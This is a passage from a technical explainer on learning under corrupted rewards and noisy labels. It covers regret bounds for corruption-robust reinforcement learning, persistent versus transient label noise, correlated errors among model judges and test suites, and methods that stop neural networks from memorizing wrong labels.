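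The table shows the values of these bounds, and of two others from the same period, for a million episodes with every constant set to 1. The usual √T term is 1,000, and the largest possible regret is a million.

| Regret bound | C = 500 | C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 751,000 | No useful guarantee |
| √T + C² | 251,000 | No useful guarantee |
| √((1 + C)T) | 22,400 | 316,000 |
| √T + C | 1,500 | 101,000 |

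Under the last bound, a total corruption of 500 raises the guaranteed regret only from 0.001 to 0.0015 per episode, and this average keeps falling if training continues after the adversary's budget runs out. Corrupting 10% of the episodes raises it to about 0.1. If the adversary keeps corrupting 10% of them, C grows along with T, and the average never falls below about 0.1.

A fixed budget matters more when the task is easy. Wei and colleagues also prove a bound of min{1/Δ, √T} + C, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. If Δ is 0.1, the first term is about 10, so a corruption of C = 500 accounts for nearly all of the bound.

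### Wider ranges and smaller weights

An agent that knows C can protect itself by widening its ranges. After n observations of an action, chance typically moves the average by about 1/√n, and corruption can move it by at most C/n. The agent therefore extends the range by

1/√n + C/n

on each side of the observed average. With C = 500, this is 0.01 + 0.05 after 10,000 observations and 0.001 + 0.0005 after a million. The true average stays inside the range with high probability, so the adversary can't make the agent dismiss the best action for good.

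This also explains why the regret is a sum of two terms. An agent that chooses the action whose range has the highest top end loses at most the width of that range. Adding these widths over T rounds gives a term proportional to √T from chance and a term proportional to C from corruption, up to a logarithmic factor.

Most tasks have too many states to keep a separate average for each, so the agent fits a function to features of states and actions. One unusual observation can then shift the whole fit, as a distant point can tilt a line fitted to a cluster. Wei and colleagues show that a simple extension of the standard algorithms to linear functions can have regret of order √(CT).

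In 2022, He and colleagues avoided this for linear functions by giving less weight to observations in unfamiliar situations. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more general functions. The agent calculates an uncertainty U for each observation, which is high when the earlier data contain little information about that situation. Corruption of size c can disturb the fit in proportion to U × c. If the agent multiplies the observation's weight by a/U whenever U exceeds a chosen cap a, the disturbance is at most proportional to a × c. With a total corruption budget of C, the combined disturbance is at most proportional to a × C, so setting a to 1/C keeps it bounded whatever the budget is.

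In unfamiliar situations, the agent discounts uncorrupted observations as well as corrupted ones, so it learns more slowly. Its regret again has one term proportional to √T and another proportional to C. This guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the agent's action before deciding how to change the reward. In the earlier model, the adversary had to decide before seeing the action.

In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He and colleagues (2024) adapted the weights for agents that learn a model of where their actions lead. They also proved a lower bound on the loss, proportional to H × d × C, for linear problems with d features and episodes of H steps. The loss per unit of corruption can therefore be much larger than in the example with two ads.

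### When the agent doesn't know the budget

An agent rarely knows C. If it guesses too low, its ranges may exclude the true values, and if it guesses too high, it explores for too long. If it guesses 100,000, for example, even an action it has observed 100,000 times has a range that covers every possible reward.

If the adversary can change only rewards, the agent doesn't need to guess the corruption budget C. Some algorithms guarantee regret of about √T in observed rewards, even if an adversary sets every one. Corruption can change the best policy's total and the agent's total by at most C each, so regret in true reward is at most about √T + 2C.

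This doesn't work if the adversary can also change where actions lead, because no algorithm can guarantee low regret against unlimited changes of that kind. A √T bound is also no tighter for easy tasks. For bandits, the 2018 paper instead ran several learners in parallel, each more tolerant of corruption than the last. The more tolerant learners act less often. If 500 rounds are corrupted, a learner that acts in one randomly chosen round in 500 encounters only one of them on average. It learns slowly, but it can correct a faster learner that has wrongly discarded a good action.

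Each of these learners chooses at random among the actions it has not ruled out, which works poorly over long episodes. If an episode has 20 steps with two actions at each, random choices follow the best path about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues therefore combine the parallel learners with optimism, which directs the agent toward promising states.

Wei and colleagues run several algorithms, each designed for a different value of C, and choose one at random in each episode. Suppose the algorithm designed for C = 100 collects less reward than the one designed for C = 1,000, by more than its guarantee would allow if C were 100. The agent then rejects 100 as too low and stops using that algorithm. The comparison adds so little regret that the total is still of order √T + C.

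### A constant share of corrupted rewards

If an adversary can corrupt a constant share of rounds, more data cannot remove the loss. Suppose ad A gets a click 50% of the time, and ad B gets one either 60% or 40% of the time. An adversary who can change the outcome in 10% of rounds can make B's rate look like 50% in both cases, by hiding clicks in the first and inventing them in the second. The website cannot tell the two cases apart, so in at least one of them it loses an average of at least 0.05 clicks per round. That adds up to at least 50,000 clicks over a million rounds and 500,000 over ten million.

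The standard model of such corruption is Huber contamination, in which the adversary replaces each observation independently with probability ε. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies this model to Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each state. Standard Q-learning updates the table after every step, so a single false reward enters it directly, and later estimates build on the error.

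Their algorithm collects a batch of observations before each update. For each state and action, it uses half of the observed rewards to find cutoffs for extreme values, then clips the rewards in the other half to these cutoffs and averages them. The number of updates grows only with the logarithm of T, so each batch is large. The algorithm requires ε as an input, and the analysis assumes that a fixed policy collects the data and visits every state and action often enough.

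The error bound in the table has one part that shrinks as 1/√T and another, of order √ε, that does not shrink as T grows. When the adversary changes only rewards, the √ε part matches a lower bound. In earlier work, this part grew when the agent rarely visited some state-action pair, but larger batches remove that dependence.

The remaining error is of order √ε, not ε, because the analysis allows rare but very large honest rewards. Suppose ε is 1% and the learner observes a reward of 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The true reward might always be 0, with the adversary inserting the tens, or the tens might be genuine, with the adversary imitating honest rewards. The learner can't distinguish these cases from its observations, but the true average is 0 in the first and 0.1, or √0.01, in the second. If the learner knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can limit every observation to that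 range, and corrupting 1% of them then shifts the average by at most 0.01.

### Corrupted human preferences

Human feedback often consists of comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Ni and Lai (2026) study this kind of feedback in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. In each episode, a person compares the agent's behavior once with a fixed reference. An adversary sees the answers and can flip at most C of them over K episodes. The agent is given an upper bound on C and uses it to widen its range of plausible rewards. It also gives less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about, and sets each weight before seeing the answer.

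Their agent tries to improve its worst outcomes, measured by the average true reward over the worst share α of episodes. Leaving out the other factors, its regret is at most of order

√(K/α) + C/α.

When α is 1, all outcomes count equally, and for a million episodes with 500 flipped answers the usual term is 1,000 and the corruption term is 500. When α is 0.1, only the worst 10% of outcomes count, and the terms are about 3,200 and 5,000. The corruption term is now larger because the adversary can concentrate the flips on the few outcomes that count. In simulations of four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced regret compared with a version that allowed for corruption but didn't use the weighting.

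If the adversary can instead corrupt a constant share ε of a stored dataset, some loss again remains however large the dataset is. The amount of loss depends on what the dataset covers. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study several agents that learn from stored comparisons and look for policies from which no agent would gain by deviating alone. If the data represent every relevant situation well, the bound on what the agents could still gain by deviating is nearly proportional to ε. If the data cover only one such set of policies and the deviations of single agents from it, the bound grows as √ε. For ε = 1%, the bounds are roughly 0.01 and 0.1, before other factors.

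Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, also find a remaining loss of order √ε when the stored data cover only one good policy. Their method works even when there are more features than recorded trajectories, as long as only a few features matter.

Poor coverage helps an adversary because the corruption budget is a share of the whole dataset, while the damage depends on how often the best policy visits the states whose data is corrupted. Suppose the best policy spends half its time in states that make up only 2% of the data. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of the dataset can then falsify half of the data from those states.

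## Transient and persistent noise: whether asking again helps

Suppose a learner can request the label of any item x, and can repeat the request any number of times to check the answer. Learning theorists call each such request a membership query. Let e(x, t) be 1 if the answer to the t-th request for x is wrong, and 0 if it is right.

- Under transient noise, e(x, 1), e(x, 2) and so on are independent draws, each equal to 1 with probability η.
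- Under persistent noise, chance picks e(x, 1) once and every later answer repeats it, so e(x, t) = e(x, 1).

Papers use different terms for persistent noise. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) calls the errors "recurrent", and *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) uses "independent noise without resampling".

### What a second answer is worth

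Suppose a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate, and each label is wrong with probability η = 0.3. After one spam label, the message is 70% likely to be spam. Under transient noise, two spam labels have probability 0.7² = 0.49 if the message is spam and 0.3² = 0.09 if it is legitimate, so the probability that it is spam rises to 0.49/0.58, or 84%. A third spam label raises it to 93%.

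Under persistent noise, two spam labels in a row are as likely as one, with probability 0.7 if the message is spam and 0.3 if it is not. The second label therefore adds no information, and the message is still 70% likely to be spam after a thousand requests.

A learner facing transient noise can therefore take a majority vote. The majority of three answers is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are, which has probability

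3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

at η = 0.3. The table gives the error of the majority for other cases, and the number of votes that brings it down to 1%.

| Error rate of one answer | Three votes | Five votes | Votes needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 31 |
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | About 540 |

By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority of k votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2k(½ − η)²). To guarantee an error of at most δ, it is enough to have

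k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(½ − η)²).

At η = 0.3, this formula gives 58 votes for an error of 1%, although 31 are enough. Each further tenfold reduction in the error takes about 29 more votes by the formula.

A learner that needs many correct answers at once must make each one more reliable. For a 99% chance that 1,000 answers are all correct, the formula gives 144 votes per answer. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2026) explains that, in general, a computation that needs R exact answers needs at most about R log R noisy ones. According to *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Sakakibara proposed this model of noisy queries in 1991, with repetition as the general remedy.

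Repeating every request the same number of times is wasteful. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) studies searches in which each candidate, such as a possible drug molecule, gets a noisy score from a simulation or laboratory test. In one numerical experiment, scoring every candidate eight times took about 1,000 evaluations. Repeating the measurement mainly for candidates near the target took 273 to 594 evaluations and gave equally correct results. The paper also warns against storing scores for reuse, a common way to save computing time, because reusing a stored score repeats its error, as reusing a stored label does.

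### Checking for each kind

Labelling the same items twice reveals transient noise. Two answers disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 42% at η = 0.3, so the learner can estimate the error rate η from the disagreement rate. Under persistent noise the two answers always agree, as they also do when there is no noise, so perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct.

Most annotators make both kinds of error. Suppose one has a fixed wrong opinion about 10% of messages and also slips on 20% of her answers. A single answer is wrong 26% of the time. If she labels the same message twice, her two answers disagree 32% of the time, which reveals the slips but not the wrong opinions. Taking the majority of her repeated answers reduces her error toward 10%, but not below it.

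### Related items in place of repetition

When repeating a question doesn't help, the learner can ask other questions whose correct answers bear on the first. In sorting, for example, suppose each comparison between two items has a fixed chance of being wrong, and repeating it gives the same result. The learner can still detect that an item is far from its proper place by comparing it with many others, because the errors in those comparisons are independent. But when two items have neighboring ranks, the learner has little evidence of their order except their direct comparison. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) shows that perfect sorting is impossible, but that for error rates below one quarter, an algorithm can put each of n items within about log n places of its true rank. No algorithm can guarantee a displacement of smaller order.

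Letting the learner choose its questions can also make hard problems easy. In the parity problem from the section on random classification noise, the label records whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2018), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, point out that the problem becomes easy if the learner can change one digit of a random string and ask for the new label. The correct label changes only if that digit is in a secret position. At η = 0.2, comparing the two noisy labels correctly shows whether the position is secret 68% of the time.

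Under persistent noise, the learner can make the same change to other random strings and vote over the results, because asking about the same two strings again would be useless. For strings with 100 positions, 143 random strings and the 100 neighbors of each are enough to find the whole secret with 99% probability. This takes about 14,400 labels and almost no computation, whereas no known efficient algorithm solves the problem from random examples.

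Peng (2026), in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*, finds a similar advantage for a set of strings whose corruption is fixed. If noisy parity is hard, no efficient learner can recover even the set's approximate structure from random members alone, but an efficient learner can do so if it can also test chosen strings for membership. Testing the same string twice always gives the same result, so the benefit comes entirely from choosing new strings. Some ambiguity remains however many strings the learner tests, because the observed set could be complete or could be half of a larger set whose other half is missing.

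### Why independence between items matters

Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman (2001), in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, worked out when a learner can treat persistent noise as transient. If the learner's items almost never repeat, the two kinds of noise produce the same data. For example, a million random 100-bit strings contain a repeat with probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The statistical query correction for random noise works unchanged on such strings, because it requires only that errors on different strings be independent.

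A learner that chooses its own questions may ask the same one more than once. Jackson and colleagues study an algorithm that looks for parity rules that match the correct labels unusually often. It takes pairs of strings with the same ending but independently chosen beginnings, and writes their labels as +1 or −1. It multiplies the two labels in each pair by a known sign, then averages the results. For two different strings, noise shrinks the expected product by a factor of (1 − 2η)², so the learner divides by this factor, which is 0.16 at η = 0.3.

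Sometimes the two beginnings are the same, so the pair is one string twice. Under persistent noise both labels then have the same error, which cancels in the product and leaves 1. If the beginnings are one digit long, this happens in half of all pairs. Dividing by 0.16 would turn the 1 into 6.25, so Jackson and colleagues correct these pairs separately. A string almost never appears in two different pairs, because each new pair has fresh random digits in at least half of its positions.

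They use this to learn rules made of alternatives, such as "a link and an urgent tone, or an attachment and an unknown sender", when all strings are equally likely. Their proof also corrects an earlier one by Jackson, whose algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to examples that its current rules get wrong. The earlier proof did not account for noisy labels distorting these weights. The new version computes each term, including its weight, once with the observed label and once with the opposite label, and combines the two so that the noise cancels on average.

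Persistent noise still limits how confident a learner can be. If there are only eight possible items and η is 0.3, the noise flips all eight labels with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, and asking again would not reveal it. For strings of 100 digits this risk is negligible. A more serious limitation is that the method needs a rule that connects the items. If the correct labels follow no pattern, the other items' labels provide no evidence about any given item, which stays 30% likely to be mislabeled.

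### Questions close to real examples

Human annotators may be unable to answer the questions such algorithms generate. In 1992, Lang and Baum ran experiments with handwritten characters and found that many of the generated images looked meaningless to people. Awasthi and colleagues therefore let the learner change only a few features of a real example. For example, a doctor might be asked to reconsider a patient's record with two or three entries altered.

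One of their algorithms learns decision trees, which classify an item through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. To test whether three features matter in combination, it takes a real example, requests labels for all eight versions of those features, and averages the labels with suitable signs. It then squares the result and averages the squares over many examples. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and η = 0.3. If the average square would be s without noise, its expected value with noise is 0.16s + 0.105, so the learner can estimate s by subtracting 0.105 and dividing by 0.16.

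Persistence does no harm here, because the algorithm almost never requests the same label twice. Two random examples with 1,000 yes-or-no features differ in about 500 of them, so changing ten features in each cannot make them identical.

The method depends on errors being random. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if the labels may depart from the rule in any way, asking about examples with a fixed number of features changed gives no real advantage over using examples drawn uniformly at random. In their proof, they place the informative examples so far apart that no small change leads from one to another, and label everything in between at random, so an example's neighbors provide no information about it.

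### Optimization when each measurement has a fixed error

Averaging over related items also works for numerical scores. Suppose a city wants to place clinics at k of n possible sites to reach as many people as possible. Each additional clinic adds less than it would have added to a smaller set, a property called submodularity. The city can estimate the reach of any set of sites, but each estimate is the true value times a random factor, and repeating the estimate gives the same number.

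At each step, the usual method adds the site that gives the highest estimate. When errors are fixed, this favors sets whose random factors happen to be high. Hassidim and Singer (2016), in *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, instead judge a site by averaging over many sets that contain it. For example, they can set aside ten other sites and combine the candidate with each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of those ten. Each combination has its own random factor, so averaging reduces the noise about 32-fold. The ten sites become part of the final choice, which lowers its value only slightly when k is large. For smaller k, the algorithm averages over sets that differ from the candidate set in one member.

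For k above 2, these algorithms come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value when n is large. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more, even with exact values. But if the city may choose only one site, no algorithm can guarantee more than about half. Suppose one site reaches 2,000 people, every other site reaches 1,000, and any two or more together reach 2,000. Larger sets all have the same value, so an algorithm can identify the best site only from the estimates for single sites, and it gets one noisy estimate for each. If the noise often doubles a value, many of the other sites look as good as the best one.

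The small-k algorithm can also need a very large number of estimates. In *Efficient Submodular Optimization under Noise*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that coming within ε of the 63% takes at least about n^(1/ε) estimates, or 10³⁰ for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. They reduce this to a polynomial number by starting from a reasonable set and swapping one member at a time. Their method compares the values of whole sets, which noise distorts less than it distorts the small gain from adding one site.

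The approach fails when different sets share their errors. In an example by Hassidim and Singer, one item is worth a large amount M, every other item is worth 1, and a set is worth as much as its best member. The noise divides the value of every set containing the special item by M. Every request then returns 1, so the learner can only pick an item at random.

The learner can handle a milder kind of sharing, in which only sets that differ in at most d members can have related errors, by averaging over sets that differ in more than d members. The 63% guarantee still holds as long as d is at most of order √k for large k, or a constant for small k. The averaged sets must therefore be similar enough for their true values to be related but different enough for their errors to be independent.

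### Errors that an adversary fixes in advance

An adversary can exploit the same weakness with much smaller errors. Hassidim and Singer prove that if the adversary can change each value by a small fixed percentage, no algorithm with a feasible number of requests can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the best value, which is 1% when n = 10,000. Random errors of the same size would barely lower the 63% guarantee. Huang and colleagues report that the usual method tolerates adversarial errors if their size shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

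Theorists often limit the number of lies in answers to yes-or-no questions. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, describes a game proposed by Stanisław Ulam. One player thinks of a number up to a million, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, but the first player may lie once or twice. Without lies, 20 questions are enough. If at most one answer is a lie, the second player can ask each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, which takes at most 41 questions. If the lie is persistent, so that the first player repeats it whenever the question is repeated, the answers agree and asking again does not reveal the lie.

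*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies persistent wrong answers about preferences. The learner looks for rules such as "with fish, prefer white wine to red" by asking a user to compare two meals that differ in one feature. An adversary chooses in advance which comparisons the user will get wrong.

Suppose a meal has n yes-or-no features, and a preference about one of them can depend on k others. A rule for one combination of those k features shows up in 2^(n−1−k) comparisons, since the other n−1−k features can take any values. For n = 10 and k = 3, this is 64 of the 5,120 possible comparisons. An adversary who corrupts all 64, whether with wrong answers or with "I don't know", can hide the rule completely. If k is 9, one corrupted answer is enough.

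Alanazi and colleagues correct for noise by replacing each answer with a majority vote over a small group of related comparisons. This works if most answers in every group are correct.

### Errors that similar items share

The difference between independent and shared errors can be expressed in numbers. Suppose each of N labels is wrong with probability η, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the share of wrong labels is then the same as for

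N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent labels. If ρ is zero, this is N. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand labels are worth about ten independent ones, and so are a million.

Hassidim and Singer describe noise as correlated in time (across repeated requests) or in space (across different items). The table shows what averaging can do in each case.

| | Errors independent across items | Errors shared by similar items |
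|---|---|---|
| New error at each request | Repeat the request, or average over related items | Repeat the request |
| Same error at every request | Average over related items | Neither removes the error |

The upper right cell covers an annotator who misreads all invoices one afternoon because she is tired. She will probably read them correctly the next day. The invoice rule belongs in the lower right cell.

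Detecting systematic error, the persistent kind that similar items share, requires some trusted checks. An investigator can use them to measure how often two similar items are both wrong. At a 30% error rate, this happens 9% of the time if the errors are independent and 30% of the time if the items always share them. An investigator can also train a model to predict the errors in one set of audited items and test it on another. If the model predicts them better than chance, a learner could pick up the same pattern. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that no pattern exists, since a different model might find one.

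### Annotators, model judges and test suites

Suppose five employees label mail using a guideline that is wrong about 5% of messages, and each also makes a random slip on 10% of messages. A single employee's labels are wrong 14% of the time. A majority vote reduces this to 5.8%, but only by removing slips. Voting favors whichever label is more common, so it makes the labels worse on the messages that the guideline gets wrong. On those messages, a single employee is wrong 90% of the time, because a slip sometimes produces the correct label by accident, while the majority is wrong 99% of the time.

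Language models that judge text can make the same errors even when different companies built them. If nine judges each erred independently on 20% of items, their majority would be wrong 2% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another or best explains it, using items that 100 people had labeled. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. By the formula above, 2.2 votes would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.39. According to the paper, no weighting of the votes can recover information that the judges don't supply.

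*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined confident errors by a judge called Jev. In 83 of these cases, all of a group of stronger language-model judges also gave verdicts, and the median verdict of three of those judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 82. The sample contains only cases that Jev got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the judges err together overall. Some reference labels may also be mistaken, and agreement against a mistaken label would count as a shared error. Still, no jury tested was clearly better than the best single judge on any set of items.

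A model that chooses its words partly at random can give different verdicts when asked the same question several times. Taking a majority vote reduces this variation. As the number of votes grows, the result converges on the verdict the model gives most often, which may be wrong.

A deterministic test suite gives the same program the same result every time, so its errors are persistent. They are usually systematic too. If no test uses an empty file as input, every program that fails only on empty files will pass, and checking more such programs will not reveal the error. Tests that sometimes fail because of network delays have transient errors, so running them again can help.

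An error can repeat every time a learner asks without being systematic. If a storage fault reversed a random 10% of a company's recorded test results, the database would return the same wrong results every time, but a learner could average out the errors over many similar programs.

### One dataset read many times

The same distinction applies to ordinary training data. Suppose the careless employee labels 10,000 messages once, and a learning program reads them ten times. The program has read 100,000 labels, but they contain only 10,000 independent draws of the error. If about half the messages are marked as spam, an estimate of that share will typically be off by about 0.5 percentage points, whether the program reads the messages once or ten times. With 100,000 different messages, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.16 points. Repeated passes may still help the program fit its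 model, though a large neural network may eventually memorize the wrong labels.

In a single pass over fresh messages, no message appears twice, so it doesn't matter whether the employee would repeat her mistakes. The guarantees for random classification noise apply, and her errors on different messages are independent. The company could also have her relabel the same messages before each pass, which would make the noise transient if she judged each message anew instead of copying her earlier label. Neither approach helps with the invoice rule, which makes the same errors on fresh messages.

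## Neural networks that see the same wrong labels many times

A simple spam filter cannot learn the careless employee's mistakes, no matter how many times it trains on her stored labels, because no simple rule reproduces errors scattered at random. A large neural network can treat every message separately, so it can learn the mistakes one by one.

### Networks can fit any labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks in the usual way. One network learned 100% of the random training labels but classified 9.78% of new images correctly, about as many as random guessing among the ten classes would. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its whole training set and classified 85.75% of new images correctly. On ImageNet, a larger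 collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

These networks had more than enough adjustable weights to fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d features. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights would be enough, and the network in the experiment had 1.65 million. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result was puzzling. If training could only reach simple rules, random labels would have left a high training error. Training can evidently reach very complicated rules, yet with real labels it finds rules that work on new images.

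Zhang and colleagues attribute the memorization to the random labels staying the same from one epoch (a full pass through the data) to the next. If the labels had been randomized again before every epoch, the network would have had nothing lasting to memorize.

Training ends with the network reproducing the wrong labels because doing so lowers the loss. If 700 of 1,000 similar spam messages are labeled "spam" and 300 "legitimate", a filter that must treat them all alike minimizes cross-entropy by giving each a 70% probability of being spam. A network that can tell them apart gets a lower loss by giving each message's recorded label a probability of 100%, which reproduces all 300 errors.

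### Why the regular pattern comes first

Networks learn some labels faster than others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points. With real data, the network got many of the same examples right every time and many others wrong every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. When the researchers randomized 20% to 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell.

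The 1,000 spam messages illustrate this. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes the prediction toward its label with a strength equal to the difference between them. An untrained network gives every message a probability of about 0.5, so the 700 correct labels push toward "spam" with a total strength of 350 and the 300 wrong ones push the other way with 150. The prediction therefore rises for all the messages, including the mislabeled ones. At 0.7 the two totals are equal, at 210 each. But each wrong label now pushes with strength 0.7 and each correct one with only 0.3, so when the network starts learning details peculiar to single messages, it learns mostly from the errors.

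In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) prove that even a linear classifier goes through both phases when the examples form two clusters and have nearly as many features as there are examples. The classifier first gets better at predicting the true labels of mislabeled examples, then eventually memorizes every wrong label. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) summarizes related work, which found that deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorize noise late.

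A network first learns whatever pattern many labels share, even if the pattern is wrong. In the fake parcel notices, 70% of the labels are wrong, so the network moves toward the wrong answer from the start. A network can also learn correct labels late. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) cites work by Vitaly Feldman showing that datasets contain many examples with features that occur only once. A network has to memorize such examples to predict them correctly.

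### Stopping early and keeping early predictions

The simplest way to limit memorization of wrong labels is to stop training when accuracy on held-out data peaks. This assumes that the network learns most of what is correct before it memorizes much of what is wrong. Stopping then also keeps the network from learning rare examples, which it would have memorized at about the same time as the errors.

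Early-learning regularization lets training continue. For each example, Liu and colleagues keep a running average t of the network's past predictions. They add the following term to the loss for the current prediction p:

λ ln(1 − p·t),

where λ is a chosen weight and p·t, the sum of the products of matching probabilities, is large when p and t agree. Suppose a spam message has the wrong label "legitimate", and the running average gives it a 90% probability of being spam. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the network's probability of spam is zero. With λ = 3, the total loss is lowest at about 94%, so the network keeps its early answer.

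In a CIFAR-10 test with 40% of labels randomized, this raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%. When 40% of the labels in certain classes were instead changed to similar classes, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.1%.

The method assumes that early predictions are better than the labels they contradict. If a parcel notice is correctly labeled as spam but the running average gives it only a 10% probability of being spam, the same formula holds the prediction at about 6%, so the added term keeps the network from correcting its early mistake.

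### Training on the examples with small losses

Another approach is to leave out examples that the network finds surprising. Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) introduced, trains two networks with different random starting weights. For each small batch of examples:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example.
2. Each selects the examples with the smallest losses. The share it selects starts near 100% and falls over the first ten epochs to one minus the noise rate.
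3. Each network trains on the examples that the other selected.

A network that selected its own training examples would keep training on any wrong label it had already accepted. Two networks may make different mistakes, so having each select examples for the other can stop an error from reinforcing itself.

Han and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and averaged accuracy over the last ten epochs. When half the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, Co-teaching reached 91.3%, compared with 66.1% for ordinary training. When 45% of each digit's labels were changed to one other digit, it reached 87.6%, compared with 56.5%. Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known.

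The method also assumes that wrong labels have larger losses than correct ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages have wrong labels, and the networks discard the 1,000 with the largest losses. If 300 of those are unusual messages with correct labels, 300 wrong labels remain in the training set and the filter never learns from those unusual messages. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) cites a finding that small-loss selection favors easy categories.

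Errors do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of input. If 70% of spam parcel notices are wrongly labeled "legitimate", a network can learn to give these notices a 30% probability of being labeled "spam". The correct label then has a loss of 1.20 and the wrong label a loss of 0.36. Selecting low-loss examples therefore discards the correct labels first, and the share of wrong labels among the remaining notices rises above 70%. A second network doesn't help if it has learned the same pattern.

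### Treating suspects as unlabeled

Discarding an example throws away the message along with its doubtful label. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, keep the message. After a few epochs of ordinary training, each of two networks sorts the data for the other:

1. It fits two bell curves to the losses and computes each example's probability w of belonging to the group with smaller losses.
2. It treats examples with w above a threshold, usually 0.5, as labeled, and removes the labels from the rest.
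3. For a labeled example, the other network trains on a blend of the label, with weight w, and its own prediction, with weight 1 − w.
4. For an unlabeled example, it trains on the average of both networks' predictions.

DivideMix also blends pairs of images and their labels. This technique, called Mixup, discourages a network from memorizing single examples. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels randomized, DivideMix reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

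The sorting assumes that the two groups of losses correspond to wrong and correct labels. This assumption can fail before the sorting starts. When 40% of the labels in some classes were switched to similar classes, the first epochs of ordinary training left most examples with losses near zero, so the groups could not be separated. Li and colleagues add a penalty for confident predictions to spread the losses out.

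A table in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) shows how much the distribution of errors matters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, DivideMix scored 74.2% with 50% noise spread over all classes, but only 52.3% when 40% of each class's labels were switched to one other class.

Replacing labels can repeat the errors because the replacements come from a network trained on the same data. Fan and Li found that, for human-labeled CIFAR-100 images whose labels had been scored as probably clean, the replacement matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7%. Their method, TRACE, scores the recorded label and the replacement separately, so it can give little weight to both. Adding TRACE to three existing methods raised their average accuracy on human-labeled images by 0.5 to 0.6 points.

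*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which correct labels on hard examples and wrong labels on easy ones mislead the network early in training, and its predictions then become the new labels it trains on. The paper's method waits until the training loss has stabilized before changing any labels. It removed about 25% of label errors on average.

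### Counting errors with confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) estimates how many examples there are with each combination of recorded and correct label. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on part of the data and predict label probabilities for the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples recorded as belonging to it. This average is the class's threshold.
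3. Count an example as truly belonging to a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of examples with each recorded label, and treat disagreements as suspected errors.

Take 10,000 messages, of which 4,000 are spam, labeled by the annotator who marks 60% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail as spam. If the text determines the class, a good model predicts a spam label with probability 0.6 for spam and 0.1 for legitimate mail. The threshold is 0.5 for spam and about 0.79 for legitimate mail. All the real spam reaches the first threshold and all the legitimate mail reaches the second, which gives these counts:

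| Recorded label | Counted as spam | Counted as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 2,400 | 600 |
| Legitimate | 1,600 | 5,400 |

These are exactly right. Dividing 1,600 by 4,000 and 600 by 6,000 recovers the annotator's error rates of 40% and 10%.

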